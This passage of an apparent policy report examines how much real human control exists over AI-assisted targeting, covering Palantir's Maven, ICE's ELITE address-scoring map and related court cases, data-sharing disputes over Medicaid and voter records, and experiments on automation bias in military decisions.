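The Army seems to want more targets instead. Probasco writes that its leaders hoped for 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. Split equally among 20 people, that would allow 72 seconds of one person's time per decision. If an analyst and an approver both had to review each one, they would share those 72 seconds. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no measurement of either.

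### The claim that people choose every target

According to the Hungarian news site Infostart, Palantir says that its system makes no lethal decisions on its own and that people always control the selection and approval of targets. Louis Mosley, who runs its British and European business, told the BBC that responsibility "always remains with the military organization". The Pentagon also says that humans oversee the process. Probasco's account supports the claim of formal human control, since the software she describes sends requests to commanders under existing Army doctrine.

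It is less clear how much a person decides when software has already found the object, drawn a box around it and ranked the weapons, and the person's role could shrink further. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Maven, as a programme of record, could in theory become a platform for "doing targeting off of it", whereas it had previously proposed targets for people to review. The official was speculating about future use.

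In October Sankar disputed reports that overreliance on Maven had contributed to a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He said human error was the likely cause and that Palantir had responded by building more AI to double-check targeting work. An automated check could be valuable, for example by flagging that an image was several years old when a tired analyst had not noticed. But it would count as independent evidence only if it used information that was not used in the original assessment.

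By November, Palantir had made civilian protection part of its public case. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) linked this to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, argued that month that its products were "built to avoid war" because they deter adversaries, according to Banner and Backbone's *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs*. Deterrence might prevent some wars, but it doesn't determine whether the software identifies the right building once a war has started. To show that it does, Palantir would need evidence of fewer wrongful strikes. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced harm.

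### NATO and Ukraine

NATO acquired Maven for its military headquarters in March 2025 and declared it fully technically capable in June 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026). Germany and France have declined to adopt it for their own forces because they do not want to depend on an American supplier. Mosley answered that neither Palantir nor the US government could switch off the software, and that customers had full operational control of it. His assurance covers control of the platform but not the review of individual targets.

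Ukraine developed its own system, Delta, which also combines information from drones, satellites and other sources on a shared map. Owning the system reduces dependence on a foreign supplier, but Ukraine also works with Palantir. In January 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced a joint platform with the company, the Brave1 Dataroom, which uses combat data to train military AI, at first to detect and intercept aerial threats. IBTimes UK's *Palantir News* (2026) reports that the terms remain undisclosed and that some Ukrainian defence figures want to know what their country gets in return for its data.

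## What manuals, contracts and sworn testimony show about immigration targeting software

Immigration enforcement leaves a fuller public record than military targeting because people who are arrested can sue, and judges can order the arresting officers to testify. The record on the software Palantir supplies to ICE includes a leaked user guide, contract documents, court filings and sworn testimony. Outsiders can use these sources to follow one operation from the choice of a neighbourhood to an arrest, which the published material on Maven does not allow.

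### How the three systems fit together

One branch of ICE, Homeland Security Investigations, investigates crimes, and another finds, detains and deports people. Investigators use Palantir's Investigative Case Management system (ICM) to run cases and keep records on people, businesses and vehicles. ImmigrationOS is a layer on top of ICM. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) lists among its publicly described functions setting enforcement priorities, tracking people who leave the country on their own, and managing the logistics of immigration cases. ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) is the map that deportation officers use to find people.

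It is less clear how ICE bought ELITE. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* places ELITE within the ICM contract, which has a potential value of nearly $160 million, and infers that ELITE draws on an ICE database that already combines records to help locate people. ICE awarded Palantir the ImmigrationOS work without competition, saying the need was urgent and no other company could deliver. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues see substantial overlap between that work and ELITE, but say exactly how the contracts relate is unresolved. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which system's tests and privacy reviews are supposed to cover ELITE, which makes oversight harder.

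ICE's Homeland Security Investigations also spent more than $150 million on building its own analytics platform, RAVEn, before it began to retire the platform's analytical tools. Investigators complained of crashes and inadequate leads, and staff in six of the 11 field offices that the department's inspector general examined had largely stopped using the tools, according to Biometric Update's *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery*. Officials can evidently reject software that makes their work harder, but this doesn't show that they would reject software that was fast, convenient and sometimes wrong.

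### What an officer sees in ELITE

Much of what outsiders know about ELITE's screens comes from an internal guide. 404 Media published a version of it in January 2026 in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. The officer opens a map on which each pin is a potential deportation target. Selecting a pin brings up a dossier with the person's name, photograph, date of birth and Alien Registration Number, which the government uses to identify noncitizens. The dossier also gives an address and a confidence score out of 100. The addresses come from agencies including the Department of Health and Human Services.

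Officers can filter the map by categories that 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir's ELITE* lists as "Bios & IDs," "Location," "Operations," and "Criminality." They can also draw a boundary around an area the size of a neighbourhood and pull up everyone inside it whom the system counts as a potential target.

An officer who searches the map for a named person already has a reason to look for that person and wants to know where to go, so the map works as a search tool. When an officer instead draws a boundary on the same map, the software supplies the names and so works as decision support. If the agency logs only the later approval of an arrest, a reviewer may not be able to tell which kind of search led to it.

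### What an address score can justify

ELITE's score estimates how likely a person is to be found at an address. An officer needs to know several other things to make a lawful arrest.

| Question for the officer | What the address score contributes |
|---|---|
| Does the person live here? | An estimate, with no published accuracy figure behind it |
| Is the person here this morning? | Weak evidence at best |
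| Is this man leaving the building the person in the dossier? | Nothing about his identity |
| Is the person in the country unlawfully? | Nothing |
| Would the person escape before officers could get a warrant? | Nothing |

For a planned civil arrest, an ICE supervisor can issue an administrative warrant. A judge's warrant to search a home requires probable cause based on specific facts, and Biometric Update objects to probabilistic scores on this basis. According to Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, to arrest someone without any warrant, an officer must have reason to believe both that the person is in the country in violation of immigration law and that the person is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained.

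Biometric Update infers from this that ELITE suits area operations better than visits to particular homes. ICE agents generally don't have judicial warrants for civil immigration arrests, so they work on pavements, in car parks and in the courtyards of apartment buildings. They can go where the map shows many people and wait for someone to come out. An ICE officer identified in court as J.B. reasoned similarly, saying officers would go to a denser area rather than to a house with a single pin and perhaps a 10 per cent chance that the person lived there.

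That is a sensible way to decide where to wait, but it gives officers little basis for deciding whom to stop. Suppose an apartment complex houses 250 adults, and the map shows 20 pins there, each with a score of 80. If the scores are accurate, about 16 of the 20 people live in the complex. But if every adult resident is equally likely to walk out next, the chance that the next one is among those 16 is about 6 per cent. The score rates the link between a record and an address, so officers cannot apply it to a stranger outside the building.

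Some of the 16 may also be in the country lawfully. Officers testified that the map plots people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean little more than past contact with immigration authorities. The term could cover people who immigrated lawfully and later became citizens.

A good address tool could still prevent harm. If officers had a valid warrant for Adam Novak and the software had retained the address supplied by the licensing office, they would have had no reason to knock on the door at 14 Mill Street.

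### An arrest in Woodburn

On 30 October 2025 ICE arrested a woman in Woodburn, Oregon, a city where many farm workers live. She sued the same day under the initials M-J-M-A-. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered the officers involved in her arrest to appear in person, and they testified in December. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes the operation based on his written opinion and the testimony.

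The Portland field office sent the team to an apartment complex based on "intelligence". In a group chat, one officer called the place "target rich", meaning that several vehicles there had owners with a criminal or immigration nexus. Officers read out number plates at random to a colleague, who checked them against a database. They saw a man get into a white van and found that its registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming that the driver was the owner. The team later cited possible smuggling or trafficking, claims the judge called unfounded and pretextual.

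During the arrests, another officer photographed M-J-M-A- and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app. The app returned a "similar person", but the officer was not sure it was her. A second search returned somebody else. The judge noted that only fingerprints could have made her identity certain. ICE took her to a detention centre in Tacoma, Washington, that day and released her within days.

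People made decisions throughout the operation, but those decisions did not serve as a check, because officers followed each uncertain result with another enforcement step. The owner's place on a list was a reason to look at the van, but the officers still needed to find out who was driving. When two face searches gave conflicting results, the officers had a reason to stop and establish who the woman was.

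J.B. called ELITE "basically a map of the United States" and said that ICE used it to see how dense the targets were in a place. The published accounts do not show whether the field office chose this complex from the map or had another source. They support the claim that officers used ELITE to choose areas, but not that it caused this arrest.

The judge also pointed to testimony that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". J.B. said that the app could show 100 per cent for an address where the person did not live, and that officers had to check what it gave them. The Daily Beast's *ICE Agents Admit Using Creepy Spy Tech in Deportation Frenzy* also reports that he acknowledged the apps could be wrong. His testimony is a user's impression, not an error rate, but it deserves some weight because he gave it under oath as a witness for the agency that uses the tool.

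Another agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, although department officials had repeatedly denied that officers had quotas. A team with such a target has a reason to go to a crowded location rather than spend a morning confirming one person's address.

### What the judge decided

On 4 February 2026, Judge Kasubhai granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues, and he explained it in a longer opinion on 27 February. Under the order, ICE may make a warrantless civil immigration arrest in Oregon only if the arresting agent first determines that there is probable cause to believe the particular person is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained. ICE must also report such arrests to the court every 30 days and document the facts. The judge did not ban ELITE or rule on whether it was lawful.

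The opinion requires officers to base each arrest on facts they already have about that person, according to Bloomberg's *Warrantless Immigration Arrests, Detention Blocked in Oregon* (2026). The density of pins in a neighbourhood cannot meet that requirement, because it applies equally to everyone who lives there.

CBS News' *ICE agents can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon* describes other evidence the judge heard. Victor Cruz Gamez, a 56-year-old grandfather who had lived in the country since 1999, said ICE held him for three weeks although he had a valid work permit and a pending visa application. Another witness had filmed armed agents bursting into a bedroom to look for someone who did not live there. The report does not include the source of the address, so the raid cannot be counted as an ELITE error.

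The government argued that it had already dealt with the problem. In late January, Todd Lyons, ICE's acting director, had issued a memo telling agents to assess and record the likelihood of escape before every warrantless arrest. It also widened the grounds for concluding that someone was likely to escape. The judge was not persuaded that officers' conduct matched the memo. The government appealed against the injunction in April and again in July, after the judge certified a class covering people arrested in Oregon without a warrant or an individual assessment of escape risk.

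The injunction then became a rare test of whether ordering people to make and record individual decisions changes what they do. At a September hearing, an ICE officer told the court he had put false information in an arrest report, according to OPB's *Federal judge to decide if ICE violated court order over warrantless arrests* (2026). That month the judge also authorised questioning of people who knew about documents and data missing from J.B.

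On 2 November Judge Kasubhai ruled that ICE had "consistently failed to follow" the injunction (Habeas Dockets, *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*). ICE had reported 13 warrantless arrests in six months, but he found "significantly more" and ordered the agency to hand over unredacted files and body-camera footage (WorkersRights.News, *Judge finds ICE "routinely violated" his order against warrantless arrests in Oregon*, 2026). He cited testimony from a person detained in Eugene, among other evidence (Adame, *Judge cites Eugene detainee's testimony in finding ICE not compliant*, 2026).

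These findings concern officers' conduct and paperwork, not the quality of the software. They matter for human control because agencies present the officer's individual decision as the safeguard against a bad lead. A tamper-proof audit log would not have helped with the false report, because it would have preserved what the officer typed. The plaintiffs got closer to the facts by using sources outside the software: questioning of officers, other witnesses and video.

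### DHS's description and the officers' description

The Department of Homeland Security describes ELITE's output as "normalized address data", meaning addresses put into a standard format. The department says this output is not a "principal basis" for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so it does not class ELITE as "high-impact" AI. ELITE is therefore not subject to the risk-management practices that federal memorandum M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI. The user guide, however, describes ELITE as a targeting tool for identifying and prioritising "high-value targets".

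Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues think the department's description conflicts with the reporting and the testimony. The department could reply that its statement covers only the language models that extract addresses, and that no officer testified to arresting someone solely because of a score. In Woodburn, the officers said they followed the van because of a number plate and a target list.

But the department's classification does not fit the system that J.B. described, because a test of the principal basis for each arrest leaves out how officers choose where to go. Officers could use a map to choose one town over another without citing it as the reason for any arrest there. Only people in the chosen town would then face the random plate checks and uncertain face searches. If a different map would have led officers to arrest different people, it is hard to treat the map as a minor clerical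 aid.

### Medicaid records and the copies ICE missed

Someone has to decide which databases feed a platform before an officer can select any pin. The dispute over Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, shows how hard it can be to limit or reverse that decision.

Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the federal agency that runs Medicaid from sharing its data with ICE. In December 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria allowed ICE to receive basic details from those states, including addresses and birth dates, but not the records of citizens or lawful permanent residents. *ICE Is Using Medicaid Data to Find Out Where Immigrants Live* (Vollers, 2026) reports that he set no limits for the other 28 states. Excluding citizens and lawful permanent residents may have been impossible. *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement*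 (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF, warned that if the government's data resembled the data available to researchers, nobody could separate out the people without lawful status.

On 7 January 2026 the Medicaid agency sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. Court filings revealed in July that ICE had passed the data to Palantir, according to *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026). A judge had by then paused the sharing, and ICE was supposed to have deleted the improperly shared data. The Medicaid agency then sent the same file again by mistake. ICE deleted the new copy and said it had not used the file for law enforcement. A day later, a wider search found that half a dozen users still had the January file.

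Alberto Briseno, an ICE section chief, declared that he knew of no further copies, but that the searches had shown it was technically difficult to guarantee that ICE had found every version. The states asked what officials had done to make sure that Palantir and other contractors had purged the data. The government answered that staff had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and deleted it from there. Palantir later told NPR that it had purged the dataset, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *ICE was ordered to delete Medicaid data on millions of people*.

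The filings do not establish that the January file reached ELITE. If it did, deleting the file might not have removed the addresses, because a platform can copy them into merged records about individuals. Palantir's data lineage could help trace such copies, but only from when someone loaded the file into the platform. It would not show who else had downloaded the file from a chat.

In a 2025 survey by KFF and the New York Times, 51 per cent of immigrant adults were very or somewhat concerned that health officials or providers might share their information with immigration authorities. If such concerns led people to avoid the programme or give it less information, its records would also become a less reliable guide to where people live.

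### How an agent's entry led to a border stop

Errors and disputed judgements can also start with a person and spread through the software. In January 2026, people in Maine observed immigration arrests during an ICE operation called Catch of the Day. An investigator identified as J.C. created ICM records on eight of the observers because, the government says, he believed they might threaten law enforcement officers. The observers say that agents photographed them, collected details of their vehicles and ran facial recognition searches.

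One of the eight, Carlyn Williams, faced extra screening in March when she returned from Canada with her spouse. In September the government acknowledged that she was stopped because J.C. had entered her name and vehicle, according to Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*. This could have happened through ICM, which continually sends its records on people and vehicles to a database that border officers use to screen travellers, according to a 2016 privacy assessment. Not every record creates a formal instruction to stop someone, and the public filings do not identify which flag led officers to inspect Williams.

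J.C. made a judgement, and the system shared the resulting record with an officer elsewhere, without an algorithm needing to score or rank her. That officer may have had no way to know how strong J.C.'s reasons were. A review before ICM shared the record could have tested whether his judgement was reasonable. The case therefore gives some support to the argument that control has to cover the creation of records as well as the final decision.

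Correcting such a record may become harder. In June 2026 ICE ordered a new version of ICM from Palantir for about $45.8 million. It will combine case records with analysis, including links that the software infers between people, vehicles and addresses. Under the privacy rules for one older ICE analytics system, deleting a source record should also delete the analysis built on it, unless an analyst has tied that analysis to an active case. Biometric Update found no equivalent public explanation for the new Palantir system, and ICM's latest public privacy assessment dates from 2021. Williams and her fellow plaintiffs want the department to archive her records and to stop using information about the plaintiffs against them. An order to archive her records might still leave an inferred link to her car in place.

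### Voter records and the question of whether they reached ELITE

By late May 2026 Homeland Security Investigations reported that it had taken in about 50.6 million voter records from the Justice Department and another 48.4 million from what the documents call independent sources. Its Innovation Lab "enriched" the records, meaning it processed them alongside other information to make them more useful for finding targets. The legal group Democracy Forward obtained the documents through a lawsuit and released them on 7 October.

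The documents describe ELITE as a possible next destination for voter records. An ICE report dated 6 July lists enriched voter records from six states, including Michigan and Georgia, that were still awaiting a further step. A Palantir spokesman told WIRED that "voter roll data has never been integrated into ELITE", and a source familiar with the matter told Democracy Docket the same. A homeland security official who spoke to Biometric Update could not "say for sure" that the data had not been added to ELITE.

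Palantir's denial is specific, and the released records do not contradict it, since an agency can prepare a transfer and never complete it. An independent check of where ELITE's data came from would be better evidence than the denial or an official's uncertainty.

The same documents provide some of the few figures on what ICE's leads produced. In 2025 the election investigations generated more than 2,000 leads, and investigators presented 68 cases for prosecution, equal to at most about 3 per cent of the leads. Some leads may have belonged to cases that were still open. The percentage does not measure precision, because prosecutors can decline a case for many reasons and the documents do not show which leads came from software. The documents also provide little information about how ICE matched identities or how investigators distinguished outdated records from evidence of a crime.

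### The five conditions applied to ELITE

The record is most informative about the condition that a reviewer consult independent evidence. J.B. said officers had to check ELITE's output, so at least one user understood that the score was not enough. The Woodburn operation shows that a team could go ahead without a successful check, but one operation cannot establish how often that happens across the country.

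| Condition | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | J.B. described checks, but the Woodburn team did not confirm who was driving the van | Unmet in Woodburn, unknown elsewhere |
| Time | One team had orders to aim for eight arrests a day, but there are no figures for minutes per lead | Unknown, with signs of pressure |
| Competence | J.B. knew that a top score could be wrong, but Oregon officers made arrests without the required assessment of escape risk | Partly met for the software, unmet for the law in Oregon |
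| Authority to refuse | Officers could pass over an address with a low score, but nothing shows what happened if they rejected a high one | Partly met, with unknown consequences |
| Feedback on errors | ICE gave the court an incomplete count of warrantless arrests, and no public record shows that it tells users which addresses were wrong | Unmet for arrest reporting in Oregon, unknown for ELITE |

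In September 2026 Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues still found no public information on ELITE's accuracy, its safeguards for human review or the training officers receive. ICE also has not published how often officers override the software. Even a high rate would not necessarily show that officers were correcting it, since the rate could include addresses they skipped because the software scored those addresses low.

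ICE could produce a first measure of ELITE's accuracy by taking a random sample of addresses with scores near 90, having officers establish by other means who lives at each one, and counting how often ELITE was right. If it were right about 600 of 1,000 addresses, officers would know that a score near 90 meant about a 60 percent chance of being right. The sample would have to include addresses that officers had decided not to visit. Otherwise, ICE would be testing ELITE only on leads that officers already trusted.

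## Experiments on automated advice in military tasks

Neither the Pentagon nor ICE has published figures on how often people accept wrong results from targeting software. Experimenters can count such errors because they decide in advance which advice will be wrong. Participants usually make a judgement alone, then receive a recommendation and may change their answer. Switching from a correct answer to a wrong recommendation counts as automation bias, while keeping a wrong answer after good advice may be algorithm aversion. Comparing the answers before and after the advice separates its effect from mistakes participants would have made anyway.

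Psychologists first studied automation bias mainly in aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for it using a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. In 2004 the engineer Mary Cummings examined automation bias in military decisions made under time pressure, including the retargeting of missiles in flight.

### Friend or foe in ten seconds

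Earlier experiments mostly used small American samples and seldom dealt with military tasks. To fill that gap, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using a guide to features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft with parts of the image hidden. They had ten seconds for each of the first five and seven seconds for each of the rest.

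After each answer, an adviser gave a recommendation. Participants read that the adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. These three variations made eight conditions. In a ninth condition, participants got no advice and no chance to change their answer.

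Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, measured by an index that combined what they knew about AI, how much they had heard about it and whether they had used it. People with the least background had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

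These percentages count switches to both right and wrong answers, so the group that switched most did not necessarily make the most errors. The fall at the top of the scale is also based on relatively few people. Three quarters of the scores lay below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. A separate analysis somewhat supports the idea that knowledge helps. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share who used the AI's advice accurately rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

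People also switched in response to AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed less time, hid one feature completely and always came last, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from time pressure.

### West Point cadets and the public

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups faced the same nine conditions.

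Kahn and colleagues limited their main comparison to trials with AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and members of the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages look low partly because they include the trials in which the AI was right, about half of the total. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

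Even those rates understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because participants who had already chosen the wrong answer could not switch to it and so could not show automation bias. Cadets had been right in 77 per cent of their practice rounds and members of the public in 52 per cent. If both groups were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, cadets who had first answered correctly switched to the wrong advice about 11 per cent of the time, and members of the public about 35 per cent.

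Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, which would make algorithm aversion much more common than automation bias. Those figures are probably inflated. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about four ninths of them, or roughly 1,560 trials. The published total is 1,592 trials, so it seems to include nearly every easier trial with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed with the participant. About 800 of those trials would have had correct advice, so the 718 recorded rejections would mean that people turned down correct advice nine times out of ten.

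More likely, many of the 718 had already answered correctly and had no reason to change when the AI gave the same answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in a first answer. Military users sometimes reject a correct output, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did before shooting down an airliner in 1988, but these figures are weak evidence that this is the more common error.

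### Why the cadets did better

The cadets responded to what they read about the adviser's testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested. The public's rates were almost identical, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets. (Kahn and colleagues' summary tables give higher overall switching rates than their text does, but cadets switched a little over half as often as the public in both.)

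Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. However, both advisers in the experiment gave right and wrong advice at random, so the one described as well tested was no more accurate than the other. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing. Relying on such claims is a good habit if they are true, but it could make officers more vulnerable to wrong advice from a system whose developer has overstated its testing.

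The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The margins of error for the two adjusted rates do not overlap. This is fairly good evidence that the cadets were less easily misled, at least for this task.

It is much less clear that the cadets' education was the reason. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and exposure to AI helped, but in their model, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. They tested for a steady rise or fall, so they might have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey. They also did not adjust for country, although the public sample came from nine countries and the cadets from an American academy.

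The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and tools such as ChatGPT became widely available in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task does not depend on technical knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little, but they accept that some of the cadets' higher AI scores must be due to the later date. The cadets also chose to take part for a small amount of course credit, and 293 of the 529 invited did not complete the survey.

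Perhaps the cadets doubted the software more. They were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, but more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people. Among the public, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points. The cadets also had more reason to trust their own judgement. The public scored 52 per cent on the practice tasks, about what guessing between two answers would produce, and a person who is guessing loses little by taking advice.

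The experiment measured how often people followed wrong advice, but it could not measure errors of omission, because participants who got no advice could not revise their answers. The results therefore do not show whether the cadets would notice a vehicle that object-detection software had failed to mark.

### Simulated decisions to kill

People deferred far more to automated advice in the two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Each photograph carried a tick if enemies were there or a tilde if civilians were. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

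The robot disagreed with the participant in half of the 12 trials, regardless of who was right. It warned participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. They did not know that its advice was random, and they never learned whether their answers were correct. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. Under the rules, sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not avoid harm by never firing.

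| | 135 students | 423 American adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to kill or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance had little effect on how often people deferred to it. Students deferred about as often to a life-sized humanoid in the room as to one on a screen. Online participants changed 65.1 per cent of the identifications disputed by a plain device that responded in a text box, against 67.9 per cent of those disputed by the humanoid. The results are therefore more relevant to targeting software, which usually looks more like the text box.

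Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They were unsure of their first answers, rating their confidence at about 55 out of 100 on average, and those who switched had been less confident than those who did not. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. An unsure person who believes a partner is better at the task may reasonably take the partner's advice. Participants were mistaken to believe this of a robot that had given them no evidence of skill. The experiments included no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show that people defer more to a machine than to a confident colleague.

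Participants were less willing to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that bad advice to harm might sway people less than bad advice to hold back. That would give civilians some protection, but the participants were students and online volunteers, who may be more reluctant to fire than an analyst whose job is to find enemies.

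### What officers say about trust

Attitude surveys reach more experienced military personnel, but they measure trust rather than whether people follow wrong advice. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a described system to find which ones change people's answers. The officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations.

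Another survey experiment, described in Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, varied nine attributes of AI-enhanced military technologies, including how forces would use them, for what outcomes and under what oversight. Lushenko found that personnel were most comfortable with non-lethal AI and would trust lethal AI more if it protected their own troops, according to Higher Education Whisperer (2024), a blog whose writer discussed the work with him. If this second-hand account is right, trust depends partly on whom the system helps, which is separate from how often it is correct.

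Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve these technologies without trusting them. An agency's reviewers could therefore express healthy scepticism in a survey and still approve nearly everything.

In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, participants received advice on ethical military decisions from either a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often questioned its moral authority; one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer". None mentioned following it blindly. The tasks differed from those used by Holbrook and colleagues, which may explain the apparent contradiction between the results. A person could believe that a computer recognises buildings better than people do and still think it should not weigh one life against another. People may also defer to advice without describing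 themselves as doing so.

In a small study of fighter pilots and drone swarms, using different types of drone had no apparent effect on the pilots' attitudes or behaviour, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Lyons, one of the researchers, thought the scenario might not have given pilots enough reason to treat the drones differently.

### Why the rates differ

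The rates for automated advice come from different sets of trials, which accounts for part of the gap between them.

| Participants | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in nine countries (Horowitz and Kahn) | Any change of answer after advice, right or wrong | 23% |
| Young adults with university experience (Kahn and colleagues) | Switches to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong, adjusted | 18.2% |
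| West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | The same | 8.3% |
| Students (Holbrook and colleagues) | Changes of identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% |
| American adults online (Holbrook and colleagues) | The same | 67.3% |

Holbrook and colleagues' rates leave out the trials in which the robot agreed with the participant, and almost nobody changed their answer in those trials. If they are included, the students changed about 30 per cent of their identifications and the online adults about 35 per cent. Both figures are still higher than the 23 per cent in the aircraft survey, but the difference is much smaller.

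Some of the remaining difference is probably due to what participants could check. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could compare the wing and tail with a guide, whereas in the drone task the symbol was gone and they had only their memory of a briefly shown picture. The experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but both findings are consistent with the view that reviewers need evidence against which to check the software's answer. The cadets' advantage might disappear in a task where their skill at matching shapes did not help.

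Feedback may also matter. In many studies of trust in machines, participants learn the correct answer after each decision and can work out how good the machine is, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. Participants in the drone task had no such feedback, so they could not judge the machine this way. An analyst who nominates a building as a target and never learns who was inside is in a similar position.

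### What a screen task cannot show

In all these experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the recommendation. Many real users see the recommendation first. Maven draws a box around an object for an analyst to confirm, and ELITE shows an address with its score. People who haven't made their own judgement have no first answer to defend, so the experiments may underestimate how often users of such systems accept a wrong result.

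The advice was also wrong half the time, which is much worse than an army would knowingly accept. If a system were right nine times out of ten, users would have good reason to agree with it most of the time, and they might stop looking for its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. A low rate of user error in the laboratory therefore does not imply a low rate with a more accurate product.

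The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey. They were not tired from a night shift, and no lives depended on their answers. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but combat also brings distraction and haste. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* argues that a pilot who receives a rapid list of targets might overlook a civilian aircraft on it, and that the lack of time to deliberate could make over-trust worse. This is plausible, but neither the aircraft task nor the drone task tested it.

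Participants also worked alone, without a commander waiting for targets. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed such a procedure might show no personal bias, and training that officer to be sceptical would not fix the procedure. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying this with team experiments, and also testing non-commissioned officers and mid- and late-career officers.

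The advisers in the aircraft task gave only a verdict of friendly or enemy, whereas a language model can supply several paragraphs of reasons. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Their experiment does not show whether a cadet who rejected a wrong one-word verdict would also reject a wrong but fluent summary that cited three intelligence reports.

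Testing whether reviewers catch planted errors would be more realistic in a military exercise such as Scarlet Dragon, late in a long shift and with a commander pressing for targets. The organisers would need a second team to work through the same material without the software, since reviewers might make some of the same mistakes anyway.

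## Experiments on automated advice in government decisions

Unlike someone who has seen a photograph for less than a second, a caseworker or police officer usually has a file and professional experience, and sometimes a belief about the kind of person the file describes. Experiments on civilian decisions can therefore test whether people follow advice more readily when it agrees with what they already think.

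### Advice that fits an existing belief

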